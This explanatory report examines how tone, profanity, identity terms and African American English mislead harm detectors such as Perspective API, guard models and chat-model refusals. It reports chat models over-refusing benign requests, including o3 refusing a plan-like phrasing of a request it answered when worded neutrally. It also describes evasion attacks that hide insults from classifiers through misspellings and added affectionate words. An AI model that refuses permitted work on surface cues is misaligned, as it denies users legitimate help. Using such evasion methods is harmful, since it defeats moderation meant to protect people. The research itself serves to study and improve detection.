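# Tone and affect as spurious signals in harmful request detection

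## How harm detectors work and when tone misleads them

Online platforms and AI companies use software to screen text for harm. A news site may hide abusive comments before anyone reads them, and the maker of a chatbot may block requests for help with a crime. Most of these systems learn from examples that people or other models have labeled harmful or harmless, and they can pick up on tone, including swearing, anger, distress, dialect or courtesy. Tone often correlates with the labels in the training data, but in many settings it does not determine whether a text is harmful. A furious customer may only be asking how to cancel a contract, for example, and a fraudster may write courteously. Researchers call such a feature a spurious signal, or shortcut.

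### Three kinds of system

A toxicity classifier scores a text for rudeness, abuse or hate. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will switch off after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its developers trained it on comments that human annotators had labelled. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes how the service takes in a sentence or short text, with no information about the conversation or the people in it, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Users choose the score above which a comment counts as toxic.

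A guard model is a separate language model that labels a chat model's traffic as safe or unsafe. Some guards read only the user's request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that classifies the request before it reaches the chat model. Others also read the reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard from Meta that takes as input written guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user or the chat model, the conversation, and the format of the answer. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories of harm if unsafe. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs, and three quarters of these were used for training. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard trained on more than 1.19 million samples, with a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ.

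OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier isn't given the rules behind its labels and has to infer them from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the unsafe examples share a tone, the classifier may therefore treat that tone as a sign of harm. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy as input each time it judges a text, although OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better.

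A chat model can itself refuse a request, meaning that it gives no substantive help, without a second model to detect harm. Developers typically fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and may then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses they want. The model's input is the conversation, and its only verdict is the reply it writes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which phrasing changed the outcome. OpenAI's o3 received two requests for exactly the same technical information, one in neutral engineering language and one that sounded slightly more like a plan. It answered the neutral one in full and refused the other. The paper proposes a training method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, that grades the reply instead. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe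 answer earns nothing however innocent the request sounded. OpenAI's policy still calls for refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm.

Companies often run several of these systems together. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model to review it. The reasoning model can clear a harmless text that a classifier picked out for its tone, but it never receives a harmful text that the classifier missed.

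### Content and surface form

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, split a request X into two parts, X = (C, S). C is the content: what the text means and what its sender wants. S is the surface form. Liu and colleagues had formatting markers and sensitive keywords in mind for S, but tone fits the same scheme. If Y is the harm label, tone is a spurious signal when

- the label depends on content alone, so that P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C), and
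- S nevertheless correlates with Y in the training data.

A sound detector f then gives the same verdict whenever only the surface S changes: f(C, S) = f(C, S′). In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) state this requirement in causal terms. Let Z be the property that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The detector is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

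On their account, tone and harm can be correlated in the data because they share a common cause or because the method of collection selects for both. If a team gathers its harmful examples from abusive threads and its benign ones from a cooking forum, anger will predict harm in that dataset even if it predicts nothing elsewhere.

Meaning and tone are hard to separate in real sentences, since a single word can carry both. "I want to hurt my neighbour" sounds hostile, but it also states an intention, which is part of its content. Kim and Kim (2026) also separate a semantic signal from a surface signal in *Refuse without Refusal*, but they use the split to reason about influence and don't claim that a network stores the two separately. The mathematics doesn't determine what belongs on each side, and Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst and the intended use.

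### Why training favours the easier feature

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the examples, using whichever feature does this soonest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a much-cited 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues, who trained networks on images that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to get the label right. The trained networks relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped.

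LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a small two-layer network. Their inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which the network can work out only by combining them. The third entry agrees with the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly and confidently, those examples barely change its weights, and the true rule stays suppressed. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails, even with enough data to have learned the true rule if the shortcut were absent. If tone is the shortcut, it fails on angry harmless requests and polite harmful ones.

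The proof requires exceptions to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is constant, the network eventually learns the true rule but does not forget the shortcut.

How much data that takes is the subject of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule p costs L(p) bits to write down, plus D(p) excess bits for each of N examples that it predicts imperfectly, so its total cost is L(p) + N·D(p). A tone rule has a low L and a higher D; a content rule the reverse. The content rule becomes cheaper only when

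N > (L_content − L_tone) / (D_tone − D_content).

If a content rule takes 20,000 more bits to describe than a tone rule and saves 0.1 bit per example (both numbers are invented), it makes up the difference after 200,000 examples. If tone predicts the label perfectly in the data, the content rule saves nothing per example, and more similar data will not help. More varied data helps, particularly examples where tone and harm don't match. A rule's description length, L, also depends on what the learner already knows. This is one reason to expect a large pretrained language model to need fewer such examples than a small classifier trained from scratch. In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data as the theory predicted.

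Language models show related behaviour during safety training. Liu and colleagues tracked a reasoning model through reinforcement learning and found that over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests, kept rising between steps 40 and 100, when the reward was already near its maximum. The training signal then faded, leaving little pressure to correct the problem. They interpret the curves as a shift from relying on formatting cues to relying on sensitive words. Kim and Kim come closer to a causal test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, adding a stock refusal sentence before the answer only when the request contained a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% to 90% for versions trained without that pairing. Developers have since devised training methods to counter such shortcuts, with varying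 success.

### Two tasks that share tools

In harassment detection, tone is part of what the system has to judge. Jigsaw defined toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its annotation instructions let annotators apply the label for rudeness alone. That is at least defensible for a comment section, because an insult harms people when they read it, and rewriting it courteously removes some of the harm.

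Judging whether a request would enable harm is a different task, because the danger lies in what the answer would let somebody do. For most requests tone is a spurious signal, since instructions for breaking into an account work equally well whether or not the person asks politely. Self-harm is the clearest exception. A user's despair bears directly on who might get hurt, so under Llama Guard's guidelines any reply to a person who implies an intent to self-harm must point to health resources.

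Developers nevertheless reused tools and data from comment moderation to detect harmful chatbot requests. Inan and colleagues call comment-moderation services a reasonable starting point for guarding a chatbot, but list several shortcomings, including that none separates the risk in a user's request from the risk in a model's reply. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 real requests to the chatbot Vicuna, about 7% of which their annotators judged toxic. At its recommended threshold, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic requests, though 90.9% of the requests it flagged were toxic. Lin and colleagues suggest that models built on social media posts may fail to recognise the more implicit toxicity beneath users' "seemingly friendly questions or instructions". HateBERT, an open hate-speech model, caught 77.3% of the toxic requests, but only 6.3% of the requests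 it flagged were toxic.

Those systems differ in many ways besides their data, so Lin and colleagues also trained the same network on different datasets. It caught 19.0% of toxic requests when trained on Jigsaw's comments and 68.7% when trained on chatbot requests, and in the second case a smaller share of its flags were false alarms. This is good evidence that the training examples caused the poor detection. Newer models do far better on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of harm caught, of 76% to 81%, compared with 5.3% for Perspective. However, the labels in *ToxicChat* still measure toxicity, so a high score does not establish that a model judges dangerous requests well.

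The policies that guard models learn also still mix the two tasks. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* places insults and offensive language in the category "Unethical Acts", which leads to the same unsafe verdict as requests for weapons instructions. A model trained on that policy has to use tone to detect insults but disregard it when judging weapons requests. The older standard also reached chat models by another route. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it to filter language models' training text and 61 used it to evaluate such models.

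### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter blocks every rude one.

| | Rude (blocked) | Not rude (passed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Benign | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Rudeness is informative here, since 40 of the 535 rude requests (about 7.5%) are harmful, compared with 1% of all requests. Yet the filter blocks 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 5%, and misses 60 of the 100 harmful ones, a miss rate of 60%. Either rate alone would mislead, because a filter that blocks nothing has no false positives and one that blocks everything has no misses. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors come from deciding by surface form, and that loosening or tightening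 a filter only trades one error for the other.

The same cue looks much stronger in a typical training set. If half the examples are harmful, and 40% of the harmful examples and 5% of the harmless ones are still rude, a rude example has an 89% chance of being harmful (0.40/0.45). Roughly even splits are common. In Llama Guard's dataset, 52% of the prompts were safe, and Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text.

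Adding tone to a detector that also reads content can improve its average accuracy, but it can also make the detector treat identical requests differently. If 40% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones are rude, rudeness multiplies the odds of harm by eight. For a request whose content alone suggests a 10% chance of harm, rudeness then raises the estimate to 47% and its absence lowers it to 6.6%, assuming that tone and content are independent once the label is fixed. A filter that blocks at 20% will stop a rude sender and serve another who asked for the same thing without being rude. Senders with bad intentions can also easily change their tone, so the cue is least dependable against the people it is meant to stop.

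The filter can also wrongly block some groups more often than others. Suppose group A sends 1,980 of the 9,900 benign requests, and 15% of those contain wording that the filter treats as rude. For everyone else, group B, the figure is 2.5%. The filter now blocks 297 benign requests from A and 198 from B, again 495 in all. The overall rate is still 5%, but the two groups' rates differ by 12.5 percentage points. Group A sends a fifth of the benign requests but receives three fifths of the wrongful blocks. A flag can also be weaker evidence of harm for group A. If harmful requests make up the same share of each group's requests, and 40% of them are rude in each group, a flagged request from A is harmful 2.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for B.

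### Kinds of tone and the matched-pair test

"Tone" covers several signals that vary independently. Psychologists usually describe affect by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and its arousal (how calm or activated it is). Rage and panic are unpleasant and activated, quiet despair is unpleasant but low in arousal, and delight is pleasant and activated. A detector that reacts to valence will therefore confuse despair with rage, while one that reacts to arousal may flag delight along with rage.

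Profanity is vocabulary that can accompany any mood. Dialect involves both grammar and vocabulary and doesn't imply a mood. The best-documented case is African American English, a rule-governed variety used by many Black Americans. Politeness is a social convention that people can follow while making a threat or break while joking with friends. Sabadin and colleagues cite research on drag queens' "mock impoliteness", insults used to build solidarity. They also report that four hate-speech detectors handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but misjudged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, so a detector that handles one signal well may still fail on another.

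To test whether a signal affects a verdict, researchers use matched pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, such as the same request in a calm and a distressed tone. They run both versions through the detector and count how often the verdict changes. Tone caused a false positive if a benign request passes when calm but is flagged when distressed, and a miss if a harmful request is flagged when blunt but passes when courteous. Comparing angry and calm messages from ordinary traffic would not isolate the effect of tone, because angry people also ask about different things.

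Good pairs are hard to write because a rewrite that adds anger tends to add length, and sometimes new content such as a motive or a target. Veitch and colleagues note that changing a document's sentiment automatically is generally difficult. They derive a weaker check for data without pairs. Under some causal structures, an invariant detector must have equal false positive rates and equal miss rates across the values of Z, a condition known in the fairness literature as equalized odds. Passing this check does not prove that a detector is invariant, because individual verdicts can still change with tone even when the rates are equal.

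Comparisons between groups need large samples. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten language groups that all had the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per group, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups averaged 9.2 percentage points from chance alone. With 400 cases per group, it was still 4.6 points.

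## Perspective API: scoring comments for toxicity, 2017 to 2026

Researchers know more about the failures of Perspective API than about those of most moderation tools, partly because so many people used it and partly because Jigsaw published some of the failures itself. The service launched in 2017. That June, The New York Times announced that it would use the tool to open comments on most of its articles by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop. By 2021 Perspective was handling about 500 million requests a day, and it eventually covered 18 languages. Websites could decide what to do with a score. For example, administrators of forums that run the discussion software Discourse could set thresholds for warning users before they posted or for flagging a post to a moderator, according to Discourse.

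### A definition built on rudeness

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make readers leave the discussion. The definition does not mention hatred, threats or danger to anyone. In an announcement carried by SalesTechStar in 2021, Jigsaw described the scores as based on a comment's "perceived impact on conversation". Jigsaw therefore designed much of the score to measure perceived tone, so a high score for a rude but harmless comment is not always a malfunction. An annotator could rate a polite racist argument as toxic because it is "unreasonable", but might also rate it as not toxic.

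The public definition covers only rude comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could apply the label for rudeness alone, so the training labels depended more on tone than the definition does. For example, annotators could label banter toxic even if nobody would leave over it. Hartmann and colleagues point out this mismatch and also question whether toxicity drives people away at all. They cite Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who found that people spent less time on social media after toxic posts disappeared from their feeds.

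Perspective also returned scores for severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. These could have helped users separate swearing from threats, but Jigsaw gave each only a one-sentence definition and did not explain how they related to toxicity. Researchers generally used only the toxicity score, with a cut-off such as 0.7. A comment that scores 0.8 is not necessarily more severe than one that scores 0.6, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. Perspective also ignored everything after the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention.

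### Identity terms as false signals

The first well-known failure involved words that name a group of people. These words became false signals in the same way that swearing or anger can, though they are not a matter of tone. Dixon, Li and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that early models gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In slides from a Jigsaw talk, hosted by Data Council, a notice that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day scored 0.82, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

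Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from the Talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the accompanying test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

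The same calculation gives about 12% for "white", which appeared in 0.9% of toxic comments and 0.7% of all comments. A network that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity was therefore right more often than not on its training data, which contained too few neutral uses of the word to correct this association.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted 51 identity terms into them, which produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. One of the harmless templates introduced the speaker as a member of the group and invited questions, while the toxic ones expressed contempt for the group or insulted the reader. Since each template stays the same from one term to the next, a difference in score must come from the term. For each term t, they compared the false positive rate FPR_t with the overall rate FPR and added up the gaps:

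false positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|.

A model that treated all the terms alike would score zero.

To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, assuming that encyclopedia text is not toxic. They checked 1,000 passages and confirmed this for 99.5%. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic examples among texts containing it into line with the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. To test whether any extra data would have helped, they gave a control model 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

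| Version | Summed gaps, false positives | Summed gaps, false negatives | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Control | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| Balanced | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It barely changed, while the disparity in false positives fell by 29%. The false positive sums presumably cover all ten training runs, because they exceed 51, the maximum for 51 terms in a single model. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the repair and about 10 afterwards.

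So the fix partly worked. It also depended on people knowing which words needed it, and Dixon and colleagues expected more trouble with words such as "black" and "white", which have many uses. Extending the fix to tone would be even harder, because Wikipedia's articles contain many neutral sentences about gay people but very little friendly swearing.

They distinguished a model's bias from unfairness to people, which depends on how a site uses the scores. A site that deletes every comment above a threshold makes it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner and other comments later.

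### Curse words and affectionate words

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested tone more directly in *All You Need is "Love"* by scoring harmless sentences with and without a common curse word. Inserting the word raised the score of "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77, "I am so tired" from 0.06 to 0.85, and a sentence praising food from 0.02 to 0.68. The sentences in each pair differed only in the curse word, so it caused the change. They tried only five sentences, too few to estimate an error rate. Few people seem likely to leave a discussion because somebody swore while saying "I love you", although Jigsaw could reply that swearing is rude and that Perspective was meant to detect rudeness.

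The academic hate-speech models of the time had the same weakness. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five models that sorted texts into hateful and not hateful on tweets that annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful. Four of the models classified only 23% to 40% of these tweets as not hateful. The fifth did so for 89%, but this was because over 40% of the words in an average tweet were outside its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

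They then tested the reverse, whether pleasant words could hide abuse. Adding unrelated harmless words to hateful texts reduced detection in six of the seven models. The seventh had been trained on a dataset in which most of the non-hateful examples were offensive, so harmless words were not typical of either class and did little to change its classifications. Retraining the other six on altered examples recovered much of the lost detection.

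A stronger attack combined an affectionate word with a second change unrelated to tone. It reduced the F1 scores of all five word-based models to 0.01 or less. Nine insulting sentences that Perspective had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 fell to between 0.15 and 0.37, below its upper limit of 0.40 for "unlikely to be considered toxic". Because the attack made both changes at once, the Perspective scores do not show how much the affectionate word contributed.

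Gröndahl and colleagues explain that this kind of attack is possible because a text classifier weighs evidence for one class against evidence for the other, so harmless words can offset hateful ones. Weighing evidence this way works well for most classification tasks but not for detecting hate speech, because a hateful sentence makes an otherwise ordinary message hateful, and adding kind words may not make it any less so.

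### Drag queens and mock impoliteness

Those experiments used artificial edits, but Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied real posts in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*. They used Perspective to score tweets from prominent American drag queens and from other accounts, including those of white nationalists. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists'.

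They also read the tweets and found that Perspective had failed to recognise when usually offensive words meant something else in LGBTQ speech. One example, by the drag queen Darienne Lake, was "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." Linguists call this mock impoliteness. In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) follow Culpeper in defining it as impolite language whose offensive effect is cancelled by its context. It builds solidarity, and it also prepares drag queens for hostility from outsiders, who often use the same insults.

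The comparison between accounts does not give a false positive rate, because white nationalists also post about ordinary things and an account's overall toxicity level does not show how many of its tweets Perspective misjudged. The close reading is better evidence that tone misled the classifier. In it, Dias Oliva and colleagues also found racist tweets by white supremacists that Perspective had given low toxicity scores. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes later research on toxicity scoring in which the less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored, and tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be misclassified as toxic.

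Whether a high score for Lake's tweet counts as an error depends on what Perspective was supposed to detect. Díaz and colleagues, who worked at Google Research and DeepMind, point out that an annotator who sees such a tweet in isolation may be unable to tell it from real rudeness. An annotator who sees the whole conversation but doesn't know the community's habits may still assume that the tweet would drive people away. On this account, the high scores result from Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and from scoring each text by itself. More training examples would be of limited help, because the same sentence can be affectionate from one sender and abusive from another.

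They want moderators to consider how the words affect those who hear them, not only whether both parties accept the language. Two homophobes may happily exchange slurs about gay people, and a newcomer to drag may mistake a joke for malice. This describes harm better, but a classifier would need to know a lot about the people involved, perhaps including their sexuality. Hartmann and colleagues note that collecting such information creates privacy risks for the people least able to bear them.

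### Fixes that outsiders could not trace

Jigsaw was more open about these problems than most companies. After reporting the identity-term failure, it ran a public competition on the subject and released more data. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a set of nearly 2 million human-labelled comments, 450,000 of which are also labelled with the identities they mention. Jigsaw also published guidance on thresholds and descriptions of its models.

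In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues showed that small misspellings could hide insults from Perspective. Their nine altered sentences scored 0.20 or less. When Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same sentences the following year, the scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, so an update had evidently made the classifier more robust to such misspellings.

Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. It announced changes only in an online group, and said it could not cover all of them there. Outsiders therefore could not tell when a fix reached the service or whether a later update had undone it, and users could not choose to stay on an older version. The drag queen study and the curse-word test each describe Perspective at one moment, and anyone who repeated them a year later and got a different result could not have told what had changed.

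The causes of bias were equally hard to check. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective gave German texts higher toxicity scores than similar content in other languages. The German scores also clustered in an odd, spiky pattern that suggested a fault in the model, but the researchers could not investigate further without access to it. Hartmann and colleagues cite another test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also did not document who its annotators were. Researchers could show that Perspective over-flagged African American English, for example, but could not tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused it.

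### One company's scores as measure and standard

Hartmann and colleagues argue that these shortcomings also affected research, because researchers had made Perspective part of their methods. Of the 241 papers they surveyed, 83 tested Perspective and 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion. In the second group, any error in the tool carries over into the findings. When other researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33.

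Unannounced retraining could also change results after publication. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of prompts for testing whether language models produce toxic text, took its toxicity labels from Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, although the models themselves had not changed.

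The most serious criticism is that some evaluations using Perspective are circular. Some researchers labeled training data with Perspective's scores, trained a classifier on those labels and then evaluated it by how often it agreed with Perspective. In a hypothetical example, Perspective labels 1,000 comments, and its only errors are marking 50 friendly, profane ones as toxic. A classifier that copies every label would score 100%, while one that judges every comment correctly would score 95% because it disagrees with Perspective on those 50.

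Language model developers created a similar loop when they used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and later to test the finished model. If the filter discards friendly posts by drag queens, the model has fewer examples from which to learn how such language works. Testing the model's output with Perspective will not reveal this gap, because a model that avoids such language altogether gets a good score.

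The argument for circularity is logically persuasive, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a literature survey and qualitative evidence, and that nobody has quantified the effect of drifting scores and varying thresholds across the datasets. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors, which disclosed less and so attracted less criticism. In realistic tests of hate-speech detection, Perspective performed poorly but still beat the academic models.

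### Closure and replacements

Perspective remains in service until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February and is not helping users migrate. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind.

No single successor has replaced Perspective, and the available alternatives share some of its problems. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", the same behaviour Gröndahl and colleagues found in Perspective. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Guard models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma accept a written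 policy, so users can specify that rudeness alone does not count as a violation. The results then depend on the policy's wording, and researchers rarely track its versions.

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would run themselves. The tool should have citable versions, state exactly what it measures, and consider who is speaking to whom. Its scores should reflect how much people disagree about a text, and its developers should report its performance in each language. The other five requirements concern governance, such as shared funding, so that one company's departure cannot end the service. Hartmann and colleagues have not built such a tool or estimated its cost.

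An archive preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with those scores after the shutdown. They will not be able to submit new sentences. Unless the archive already includes scores for the relevant texts, nobody will be able to rerun the curse-word test on a larger sample or check whether Perspective's last version still rated drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists.

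## African American English in hate-speech training data

Jigsaw did not document its annotators, so outsiders could not determine why Perspective over-flagged African American English (AAE). With public datasets of labelled tweets, researchers can examine the tweets, the labels and how each team collected them. Studies since 2019 have used these datasets to trace how annotators' judgements of AAE lead to classifiers' errors.

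### How researchers assign a tweet to a dialect

Twitter accounts rarely give the user's race, and checking millions of tweets for dialect by hand is impractical, so most of these studies rely on a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) presented in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 59.2 million geolocated tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and noted the shares of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these shares over each user's tweets.

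The model learns a separate vocabulary for each of the four groups by repeatedly assigning every word to one of them. The probability that word w, in tweet m by user u, goes to group k is proportional to

[(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β)] × (N_mk + α·π_uk).

The first factor is roughly the share of group k's words that are w. The second combines the number of the tweet's other words assigned to k (N_mk) with the group's share of the user's neighbourhood (π_uk). V is the size of the vocabulary and β is a smoothing constant. Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10, so the neighbourhood counts as much as ten words, about the length of an average tweet. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still get a low AAE score if its words are typical of other places.

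Linguistic research on AAE provided a way to check the results. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as typical of the Black-aligned vocabulary as of the other vocabularies. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones.

The model detects AAE reasonably well, but its scores are a poor guide to race because many Black Americans do not use AAE and some people who are not Black do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of only 0.21 between the AAE score and writers' self-reported race.

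Using this model also risks circularity. New tweets often lack a location, and the model then classifies them by vocabulary alone. Respelled swear words are among the words most typical of its Black-aligned vocabulary, so a tweet can count as AAE partly because it contains swearing. That would produce some correlation between AAE and offensiveness even if annotators treated both dialects alike. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) acknowledge this possibility in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Later work uses the same model, so its errors could affect much of the literature. One example is *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), which tests ways to train the dialect signal out of classifiers.

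### Why annotators labelled AAE offensive

Sap and colleagues applied the dialect model to two widely used datasets. Davidson and others built the first in 2017 by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech. Crowdworkers labelled the dataset's 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The second, by Founta and others (2018), contains about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

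A tweet's African American English (AAE) score correlated more strongly with labels for offensive or abusive language than with labels for hate. In the Davidson dataset, the correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" and −0.06 with the hate label. In the Founta dataset, it was 0.355 with "abusive" and 0.14 with the hate label.

Some of this correlation may have arisen before anyone labelled the tweets. Davidson and colleagues explain that some Hatebase terms are common in AAE and appear on Twitter more often than the other terms on the list. The search therefore collected too many AAE tweets, specifically those containing words that outsiders find offensive. Annotators labelled 77% of the resulting dataset offensive.

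Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with paid online workers to see whether annotators were also misreading the dialect. Separate groups judged 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with five workers per tweet in each group. The control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

| AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
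|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes, offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly changed whether they took offence themselves. The tweets were the same in every group, so some of the "offensive" labels must have depended on what annotators knew or assumed about the speaker.

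However, the instructions for the dialect and race groups also told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may simply have followed that advice, and others, Sap and colleagues add, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can reinforce annotators' biases instead of reducing them.

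Prejudice is another possible cause of the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires, including a scale of racist beliefs. People who scored higher on this scale rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (r = −0.57). They also rated AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The scale did not predict how offensive people found the AAE posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them.

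A second study, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, found somewhat larger effects. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word. Sabadin and colleagues summarise this research as showing that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Their summary gets the direction of the effect right but doesn't mention how small it was.

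Most of these labels therefore seem more likely to reflect unfamiliarity with the dialect, or a lack of information about the speaker, than hostility to Black people. If so, recruiting more Black annotators might change little unless they also know the dialect.

### From labels to wrongful flags

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its verdicts on new tweets with the annotators' labels.

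| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: wrongly classified as hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: wrongly classified as hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta: wrongly classified as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Each figure is a share of the tweets that annotators had not given that label. The classifier flagged as offensive nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, five times the rate for white-aligned tweets. Not all of these tweets were harmless, since "not offensive" here includes tweets labelled hate speech. Still, the classifier added its own errors to any the annotators had made.

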